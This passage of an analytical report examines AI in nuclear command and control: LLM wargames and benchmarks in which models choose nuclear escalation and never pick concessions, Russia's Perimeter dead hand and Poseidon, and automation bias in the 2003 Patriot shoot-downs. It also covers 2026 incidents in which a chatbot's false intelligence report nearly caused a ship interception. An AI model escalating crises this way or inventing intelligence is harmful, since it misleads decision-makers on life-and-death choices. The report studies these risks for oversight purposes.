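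Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above the use of tactical weapons, so a model that went straight to the threat may be counted in these figures as having crossed the tactical threshold without firing anything. All-out war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that simulates accidents moved it to the top. That rule gave every nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of escalating by one to three steps.

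The scoring also favored escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. This makes it less surprising that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer. The game ended once a side won, so it left out the consequences a real leader would face after using nuclear weapons to gain territory.

GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75% when there was a deadline. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought the model cautious. But the deadline games also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time pressure and story. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

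*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, is a much larger test with fewer of these complications. It uses 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, with the countries and wording varied to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

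The share of answers in which a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

The gap between 1.9% of answers and 95% of games is smaller than it looks. Games in Payne's tournament averaged about 16 turns with two players, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include at least one use. Real turns are not independent, and the two experiments used different models and rules. Still, a low rate per decision can become a high rate per crisis if a model advises at every step.

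### From simulated leaders to real advice

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary responding to Payne's study, argues that such experiments test a situation that will not arise. It says political leaders have great confidence in their own judgment and would not let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or blindly follow its advice. Authoritarian rulers, it argues, would be even less willing. It also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military that found none for nuclear decisions, though a military might not publish such a request.

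This is convincing about handing over the decision, which Payne and Jensen and colleagues do not propose either, but less so about advice. The Politburo kept the decision to itself and still approved a computer model to help judge whether an attack was coming, then received its reports every month. In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz (2026) describe how something similar could happen with AI wargames. If a preemptive strike is the best move in six out of ten runs of a simulation, planners may carry that figure into their assessment of a real crisis, although it reflects only the simulation's assumptions. The example is hypothetical, and they cite no real case.

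The simulations give a military good reasons to distrust a single recommendation. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs of the same escalation prompt produced the same answer only 43% of the time. The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs and used a setting that allows random variation, but a staff officer who asks a chatbot one question will not know how much of the answer is chance. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response, as prompts written in a real crisis might well do.

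None of these experiments included a human leader who could reject the model's advice, so they cannot show whether a bad recommendation would change a president's mind or whether a good one would calm a frightened staff. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice, including advice known to be wrong, and compare their decisions.

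## Russia's Perimeter and Poseidon, and the case for ruling out such systems

Oko and VRYAN gave Soviet leaders information but left the decisions to them. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, another system from the 1980s, to work after those leaders had died. It is the best-known dead hand system, which launches nuclear weapons, or passes on the authority to launch them, if an attack destroys the leadership. CNAS authors cite Perimeter and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is still testing, as evidence that other governments may take risks with automation that American officials would reject.

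### From a detonation to a launch order

Horowitz and colleagues reconstructed Perimeter's sequence from press accounts and interviews with former Soviet officers:

1. In a crisis, someone in authority activates the system.
2. A network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors watches for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks for communications with the General Staff, the military high command.
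4. If no order to halt arrives within a preset time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system transfers launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

On this account Perimeter is only partly automatic, because people still take the last step, but they would find it hard to question the system. Depp and Scharre describe the officer who would receive the authority as relatively junior. Petrov could ask operators who were watching by other means and telephone headquarters, whereas an officer in the Perimeter bunker would receive authority only when headquarters had gone silent.

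The checks also give less protection than independent checks would. One explosion near a headquarters could set off the sensors and cut communications at once, so an accidental detonation or a single enemy warhead might meet the same conditions as a massive strike.

Accounts of Perimeter's communications check differ. In the 2019 paper, the system proceeds unless it receives an order to halt. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes a system that transfers authority if the link to the leadership is dead. The difference would matter if the General Staff were alive and connected but too confused to send an order.

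Former Soviet officials disagree about whether Perimeter entered service. In interviews between 1990 and 1993, Colonel General Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand, and possibly developed one, but had never deployed it. Colonel General Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev said the system was active, but left unclear how much of it was automatic. Both accounts could be true if Danilevich and Surikov meant a fully automatic version, but Horowitz and colleagues could not establish whether they did.

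Later Russian statements support the view that Perimeter exists. Depp and Scharre report that senior officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and "improved" in 2018. These statements are weaker evidence of its condition than of its existence, since Russia benefits if its adversaries believe retaliation is certain.

### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

According to former Soviet officers, the purpose of Perimeter, a secret dead hand, was to influence Soviet leaders. It could do this even though it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel pressure to launch before enemy missiles destroy the chance to retaliate. If a backup will retaliate anyway, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is real.

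A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much difference this could make. Let *p* be the chance that the attack is real, and *q* the chance that waiting through a real attack will leave the country unable to retaliate. Suppose that the leader considers starting a war by mistake exactly as bad as failing to retaliate. Launching at once is then the better choice only if

p × q > 1 − p

If there is no backup and waiting means certain loss of the ability to retaliate, *q* is 1 and the leader should launch when the chance of a real attack exceeds 50%. Petrov put that chance at 50% in 1983. A backup that works nine times in ten lowers *q* to 0.1 and raises the threshold to about 91%.

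The calculation assumes that the leader trusts the backup, and it leaves out the new risk of an accident involving the backup. It also matters less if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union already planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. In that case, Perimeter may have helped make the policy of waiting tolerable, but it was not the only safeguard against launching on a false alarm. No public evidence shows that Perimeter changed a leader's decision in a crisis.

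Secrecy also made Perimeter more dangerous, because American planners who did not know about it could not take into account that a strike on the Soviet leadership might set it off. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) write in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that once the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target Soviet leaders.

### Does fear for the second strike explain it?

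Horowitz and colleagues predict that states that fear losing their second-strike capability will accept riskier automation, and both Perimeter and Poseidon fit this prediction. Soviet leaders who feared a sudden American attack built Perimeter as a backup in case they were killed. American leaders, who were more confident that their forces would survive, refused to give computers the launch decision. Vladimir Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as a response to American missile defenses, which Russian leaders fear could neutralize their deterrent when combined with long-range precision weapons.

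These cases are a weak test of the prediction because the 2019 paper uses them to support it. A later case is North Korea, which in September 2022 adopted a law that calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its nuclear command system. North Korea has good reason to fear losing its leaders and its small arsenal, so the theory would predict such a law. But the automatic strike could rely on officers' standing orders rather than software.

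Other evidence suggests the prediction should be narrower. Lowther and McGiffin write that the Soviet Union was the only country to pursue an automated system for commanding nuclear weapons. It also had one of the world's two largest arsenals, with many missiles and submarines. States with far smaller forces had more reason to fear losing their weapons, yet none is known to have built a system like Perimeter. Soviet leaders seem to have most feared decapitation, an attack that kills the people who can order a launch.

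States can prepare for decapitation without an automated system. British prime ministers write letters of last resort, which tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Schwartz and Horowitz note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave subordinates authority to launch nuclear weapons in various circumstances. So although fear of decapitation may explain why a state wants a backup, it doesn't explain why the state would automate it.

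The United States also automated parts of its own system. Horowitz and colleagues describe a network, introduced in 1968, that could transmit launch orders after an attack destroyed the command centers, if a person had already activated it and started the transmission. American missiles that reportedly pointed at the open ocean in peacetime could switch to wartime targets in 10 seconds. The prediction can be consistent with these examples because it concerns only risky automation, but it then needs a definition of "risky" that does not depend on who built the system. One workable definition would cover any software that authorizes a strike or transfers the authority to order one.

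### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin, two American deterrence specialists, argued in August 2019 that the United States might need an automated response of its own. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut the warning to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. Lowther and McGiffin feared that hypersonic cruise missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could leave as little as six minutes.

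They considered four responses:

- Build forces that can absorb a surprise attack and still retaliate, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways.
- Improve intelligence about enemy preparations, and strike first if an attack seems imminent.
- Put American missiles close enough to adversaries to reduce their warning time too, in the hope of forcing them to negotiate.
- Build a command system based on AI.

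Under the AI option, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. Software would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther and McGiffin acknowledge that this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

They also acknowledge that AI has often failed and that a program cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as one learned the board game Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking time to decide, whichever remedy the country chooses. Still, they returned to the idea in March 2024 in a War on the Rocks article, "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever."

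O'Brien (2019) argues in *Whither Skynet?* that Russia's new weapons have changed little. Avangard, a glide vehicle that maneuvers in flight, is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile but slower over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. Poseidon could attack ports but could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. O'Brien concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but says they have been one for decades. This weakens the claim that the problem is new, but a president in Washington could still have only minutes to respond.

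An automated response would be a poor solution even if the warning time really were six minutes. In June 1980, NORAD took about 15 minutes to judge that the missiles on the displays were false. A system built to respond within six minutes would have to act before people could finish such a check. O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed American sensors misleading data before a war and attack them once it began. Unlike a Go program, which always has the correct positions of the pieces, a nuclear command system might be unable to verify its data about the battlefield.

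Depp and Scharre argue that the United States should respond to new threats by strengthening its second-strike capability. They also want it to explicitly renounce dead hands and any standing launch order that includes algorithmic components. They think Pentagon policy already appears to forbid such systems, but that the danger justifies saying so plainly. Members of Congress have proposed requiring human control by law.

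Lowther and McGiffin had considered a stronger second strike and saw two drawbacks. It would require a radical change to a modernization plan expected to cost $494 billion over a decade, and the country would have to accept that many Americans, perhaps including the leadership, would die before it responded. Depp and Scharre do not address either drawback. The second is weaker than it sounds, because a dead hand would save those people only if it deterred the attack, and submarines that survive to retaliate can deter it too.

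A stronger second strike requires a command system that can survive, since surviving weapons are of little use if nobody can order their launch. O'Brien suggests measures that don't require software to decide that an attack is under way: mobile command posts, spare communications, letters of last resort for submarines, and restoring midair refueling to the next Air Force One so that the president can stay aloft longer.

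### Automation as a threat

A government might also want an automated launch system for coercion. Threats to use nuclear weapons against a nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. An automated system would launch despite that risk unless it was programmed not to. Strategists compare this to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the car. The other driver then knows that they will crash unless he swerves.

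Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea in three experiments in Britain, all using an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Participants first read that Putin, without mentioning nuclear weapons, had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. They then read that he had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. Some read that people would control the launch, and others that AI would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. The members of Parliament (MPs) in the last experiment read both versions, in random order.

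An explicit threat of either kind had more effect than a vague one. In the first experiment, the share of participants who thought Russian nuclear use likely if NATO crossed Putin's red line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less consistent:

| Automated threat compared with a human-controlled one | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
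|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

A change in wording explains part of the difference between the two public samples. In 2023, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in 2024 because a real system might well include a human override. In the 2024 sample, the effect on support for defying the threat was no longer statistically significant.

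The MPs' answers are harder to explain. They put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% whether a person or a computer controlled the launch, yet they were slightly less willing to defy the computer, by 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment did not test either explanation.

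In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call shifts of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest." A real government might achieve less, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A government would struggle to prove this, since it would not want to share its source code and would have good reason to bluff. A convincing lie would bring the advantage without the danger. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues compared a state that cannot show what its software will do to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it from the car.

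Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat can work even if its target doesn't fully believe it. That is reasonable, but doubt should still weaken the threat. If an MP thought there was a one-in-three chance that the system was real, and the effect shrank in proportion, a 9-point shift would become 3 points. The threat can also backfire on the country making it. Explicit nuclear threats made the British public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, whether or not a computer was involved.

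Depp and Scharre's remedy, a secure second strike, reduces the fear that led to Perimeter, but it is less useful against a government that automates launch to help it seize a neighbor's territory. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces mainly to address the defensive motive. To counter coercion, they suggest sanctions on states that build automated launch systems, NATO wargames on how to respond, and a treaty banning such systems, although they think compliance might be impossible to verify.

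### Nuclear weapons on drones

When a crew launches a nuclear missile, a human has already decided to strike. But a nuclear-armed drone that can return to base can be sent out without anyone having decided to strike. It might be patrolling as a warning or waiting near its targets in case an order comes. While it waits, control of its weapons depends on a communications link and the software on board.

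The main attraction of uncrewed aircraft is endurance. Horowitz and colleagues report that B-2 bomber crews have flown missions of at most about 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80. A drone refueled in the air could stay up for several days, so a government that fears losing its bombers on the ground could keep some airborne. A poorer government might also find drones cheaper than crewed bombers.

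But an uncrewed drone has nobody on board to disable the weapon if something goes wrong. Designers can program the drone to return home when it loses contact, but this works only if its navigation system is still working. They can cut the communications link to make hacking harder, but commanders then cannot recall the drone. In the worst case, a third country or a group of hackers could take control of a drone and use it to start a war between two other countries.

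The US military has lost control of drones before. In 2011 an RQ-170, a secret stealth aircraft, came down in Iran after its operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan. In 2017 operators lost contact with a small Army drone in southern Arizona, and it flew more than 600 miles to Denver. The Army drone is weak evidence about a nuclear bomber, which engineers would build to a much higher standard. The RQ-170 is better evidence, because the United States badly wanted to keep it out of foreign hands. Crewed bombers are imperfect too, and have lost nuclear weapons, notably when a B-52 broke up over Palomares, Spain, in 1966. But a crew can refuse an order or notice that it makes no sense.

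The issue is practical because Depp and Scharre expect the B-21, the new American bomber, to be able to fly without a crew in the future. General Robin Rand, who then led the Air Force's nuclear forces, said in 2016 that it would carry a crew on nuclear missions, but Depp and Scharre note that this was his preference, not official policy. They want the Pentagon to declare that it will not put nuclear weapons on "two-way, recoverable uncrewed platforms," including undersea vehicles. They hope such a declaration would guide American weapons developers and influence other countries, and they compare it to how the United States renounced antisatellite weapons that create debris.

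Russia has taken a different approach with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo about 20 meters long that can cross an ocean. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives its reported range as 10,000 kilometers. Putin claimed in October 2025 that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a time. On 1 November 2025 the shipyard launched *Khabarovsk*, the first of a class of submarines designed to carry Poseidon. The navy had expected the vessel in 2020. Russian military blogs reported that it began sea trials on 17 August 2026.

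Poseidon does not appear to be in regular service yet. In July 2026 Putin said Russia was moving toward completing it and putting it on combat duty. At the end of October, the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) quoted the head of a naval support group as saying that the submarine *Khabarovsk* would join the fleet soon. Phoenix's *Nuclear Warhead Plus Nuclear Power* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the newspaper Izvestia, was more cautious. It said that delivery might take another year or two and that experts expected the first Poseidons to be on duty before 2030.

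It is unclear how much Poseidon relies on AI. A Russian source suggested in 2016 that AI might help it evade antisubmarine forces, but the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects it to use simple, reliable route planning. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it can select its own target. Its long journey poses a separate problem. Even at its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York, and the governments might agree to stop fighting before it arrived. Russia could call the weapon back only if it can send new instructions on the way, and an enemy might interfere with those instructions.

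Poseidon also exposes a gap in the proposed American renunciation. Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert quoted in the Izvestia reporting, said it could wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission when it received a signal. A Poseidon used that way would be out of people's physical control before anyone had decided to strike, as a drone bomber on patrol would be. If it is a one-way weapon, a ban on recoverable platforms would not cover it, but Depp and Scharre's underlying principle would, because it requires direct, physical human control of a nuclear weapon until someone decides to use it.

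## The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 and automation bias

Keeping a weapon under people's physical control is of limited use if they do not understand what their next action will do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen. In 2017 CNAS published *Patriot Wars*, an analysis by John Hawley with a preface by Scharre. Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after the accidents, led the Army's effort to make its crews more vigilant.

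### An automatic mode borrowed from nuclear defense

Patriot's computer uses radar data to classify the objects it tracks and to work out how to hit them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorize a shot before the system fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described Patriot as automated with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override," according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

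A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s to stop nuclear missiles. Once someone had given the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer would largely fight the battle by itself. That was reasonable for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a missed warhead would be much worse than a mistaken shot. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where objects are harder to tell apart. Hawley's early studies found its automatic mode too unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations to use against aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

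The Army changed its approach in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each step of an interception. Some crews reported close calls with friendly aircraft, but none shot one down, and the Army left the war very confident in the system. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. In a 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode. After the 2003 accidents, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

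### A minute to decide, and an order with an unexpected effect

On 23 March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew's battery appeared to be under attack, and the object did not answer their electronic identification signal. They could not easily consult anyone with a fuller picture of the airspace, because the battery's communications equipment had not arrived. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

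Commanders then had batteries keep their launchers on standby, so the computers could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. At the battalion's command post, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a missile, found none, and homed in on a nearby Navy F-18.

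An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. The system had reported a missile, and he doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. He counts only 11 engagements in the war, nearly one in five of which destroyed a friendly aircraft.

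### Authority without control

A person had to act before Patriot could destroy either jet, so both cases meet the usual definition of a human in the loop. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little basis for doubting the computer, and in the other case the tactical director did not realize that his order would launch an interceptor. Scharre uses the accidents to argue that formal authority over a weapon is not enough, and that people control it only if they understand what it is doing and have the time and information to stop it.

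By 2017, American air-defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control." Hawley writes that nobody clearly defined the term, and that officials were often satisfied with "a warm body" at the console. In his view, a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

The standby rule was a safeguard, but it gave a routine order a new and deadly effect. Planners who add a human checkpoint to a nuclear command system would need to make sure the people staffing it know what each order will trigger.

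Researchers disagree about how much better training and culture could have helped. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of four military cases, traces Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the Army's users and its software contractors, and argues that a better organizational culture would not have prevented it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, also treats brittleness as a design problem rather than an operator problem, and recommends certifying systems before the government awards a contract.

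Hawley also criticizes the Pentagon's development process, so the difference is partly in emphasis. Better software might well have prevented both misidentifications, but no software will classify every track correctly, so crews still need to be ready for errors.

### Too much trust and too little

Psychologists divide automation bias errors into two types. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice or act on a problem because the machine did not raise an alert. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice despite valid evidence against it. The Tornado shoot-down was closer to an error of commission, although the Patriot crew had less contrary evidence than that definition implies.

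Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both types in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond when gauges showed a problem. The gauges were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that announced problems and recommended responses, and was usually right. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students using it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid facing the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. At that rate, people checking a machine's recommendations would stop only about a third of the wrong ones.

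Adding a second person may not help. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make both types of error.

Professionals can make mistakes similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. In *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning. The pilots shut down the engine although other instruments showed it running normally. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

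People can also trust machines too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey ran five forecasting experiments for *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). People who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Distrusting an air defense system can be as deadly as trusting it too much. Hawley notes that a large salvo of missiles could overwhelm operators who control the system too tightly. After the F-18 accident, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they often had too little time to get permission to intercept a ballistic missile. Hawley considers it lucky that there were no more missiles to intercept.

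Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable.

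A short briefing on AI might therefore do harm by making a wary official overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already differed in how much they knew about AI, so their result does not show what training would do.

A 2025 trial in Pakistan gives some reason to doubt that training is enough to prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Doctors who received correct advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. No group worked without advice, so the gap reflects both the harm from bad advice and the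 loss of good advice.

### Why watching fails, and what might help

The general in charge at Fort Bliss, then the home of Army air defense, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect this of anyone. Attention fades when nothing unusual happens, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem unnecessary. Operators who have only been watching must also understand the situation before they can intervene. Because the computer does the routine work, their skills decline, and they have little practice when the hardest situations arise. Freedburg (2017), writing in Breaking Defense, describes the same problem in Tesla cars and Airbus jets, whose operators could not switch quickly enough from monitoring the computer to directing it.

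Hawley's remedies begin with accepting that the system can be wrong. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust it and when to look more closely. He also wants them to train on difficult cases, because rote drills make people as brittle as the software, and he wants developers to test prototypes with skilled operators while the design can still be changed. Patriot's automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. A better design would give them more chances and show them what the sensors had measured. Horowitz and colleagues favor plainer alerts that would do the same for missile warning.

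*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends designing interfaces consistently and explaining changes clearly to existing users. The F-18 accident illustrates the point, because making a launcher "ready" had different effects depending on the battery's mode.

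As remedies, the Army added oversight of decisions to fire, put situations like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that training was not much longer than before and that soldiers still moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

The laboratory evidence on remedies is mixed. In the 2000 experiment on crews, teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer errors if they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. On distrust, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people were more willing to use an imperfect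 algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Allowing slight adjustments may make good software more acceptable, but it could also make operators feel they have more control than they do.

### A Chinese ship and an Iranian school

Two incidents from the 2026 war with Iran involve newer software. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN that American forces had prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring after an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program.

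Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship*, summarizes how CNN's sources described the mistake. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation when aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board.

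CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not determine what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. Central Command, which oversees American forces in the region, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One source thought the report had "almost started a war," which is a guess about how China would have reacted.

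If the account is accurate, automation bias explains only part of what happened. The analyst trusted a chatbot, but the officers who received the report trusted its familiar format and may not have known that AI was involved. Warning them about overreliance on computers would have helped little unless the report also identified which claims came from AI and the evidence for them. CNN found that the military had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence, and they had time to do so because the case involved a ship rather than a missile.

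In the other, far deadlier incident, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab on 28 February, the first day of the war. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, had recommended the site as a target.

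Much of the public account comes from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article relaying Bloomberg's investigation, lists flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI among the causes. According to American reporting relayed by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, analysts had identified the site as military years earlier, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly colored walls and a soccer field. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

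Some Central Command staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were sound.

How much AI contributed is still in dispute. David Petraeus, a retired Army general, said he believed that a person made the final decision. Even if so, that person may not have had any real chance to notice the mistake. Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that AI-supported systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of more than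 one every 90 seconds. Planners probably selected many of these targets well before the war, so the average does not show how long anyone spent on the school. The old database entry might also have misled analysts working without Maven.

Three Democratic senators asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to investigate both incidents. Their letter relied on public reports, and IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish the failures. The Pentagon may also have few people to apply the lessons. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 positions as of February 2026.

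### From operators to a president

The findings on monitoring apply most directly to missile-warning crews, who also watch automated displays and may have only minutes to judge an alarm. American warning crews in 1979 and 1980 had an advantage over the Patriot crews of 2003 because frequent false signals gave them regular practice in doubting what they saw. Better software could remove most false signals, which would give crews more reason to believe the remaining alarms but much less practice in recognizing a false one.

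A president does not spend a shift watching a screen, so fading attention is not the main concern. The stakes are also far higher than in any experiment, which might make a president more cautious about a computer's advice. But presidents and their advisers are likely to have much less practice with warning systems than the crews do, and Hawley's argument for building expertise through difficult examples also applies to them.

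Presidents also normally hear a commander's assessment rather than a computer's output. In that respect they are more like the officers who read the report about the Chinese ship than the pilots in Mosier's simulator. They may trust an experienced general without knowing how much of the general's judgment came from software. Agreement among several advisers may add little if they all relied on the same summary. A president could ask what each sensor detected and which conclusions came from software, but this would help only if the commander knew the answers and had time to give them.

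## A proposal to guard against spoofed warning with two independent algorithms

In most of the cases so far, software failed by accident. An enemy could also deliberately cause a failure by spoofing, or feeding a sensor or an algorithm false input so that it reports something untrue. The enemy might want to hide a real launch or make a government believe it is under attack. The United States already looks for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. In 2024 Depp and Scharre asked whether any use of AI in nuclear operations should also require two independent AI systems, with different algorithms and different training data. They left the question to the Pentagon.

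### How an attacker can mislead a learned classifier

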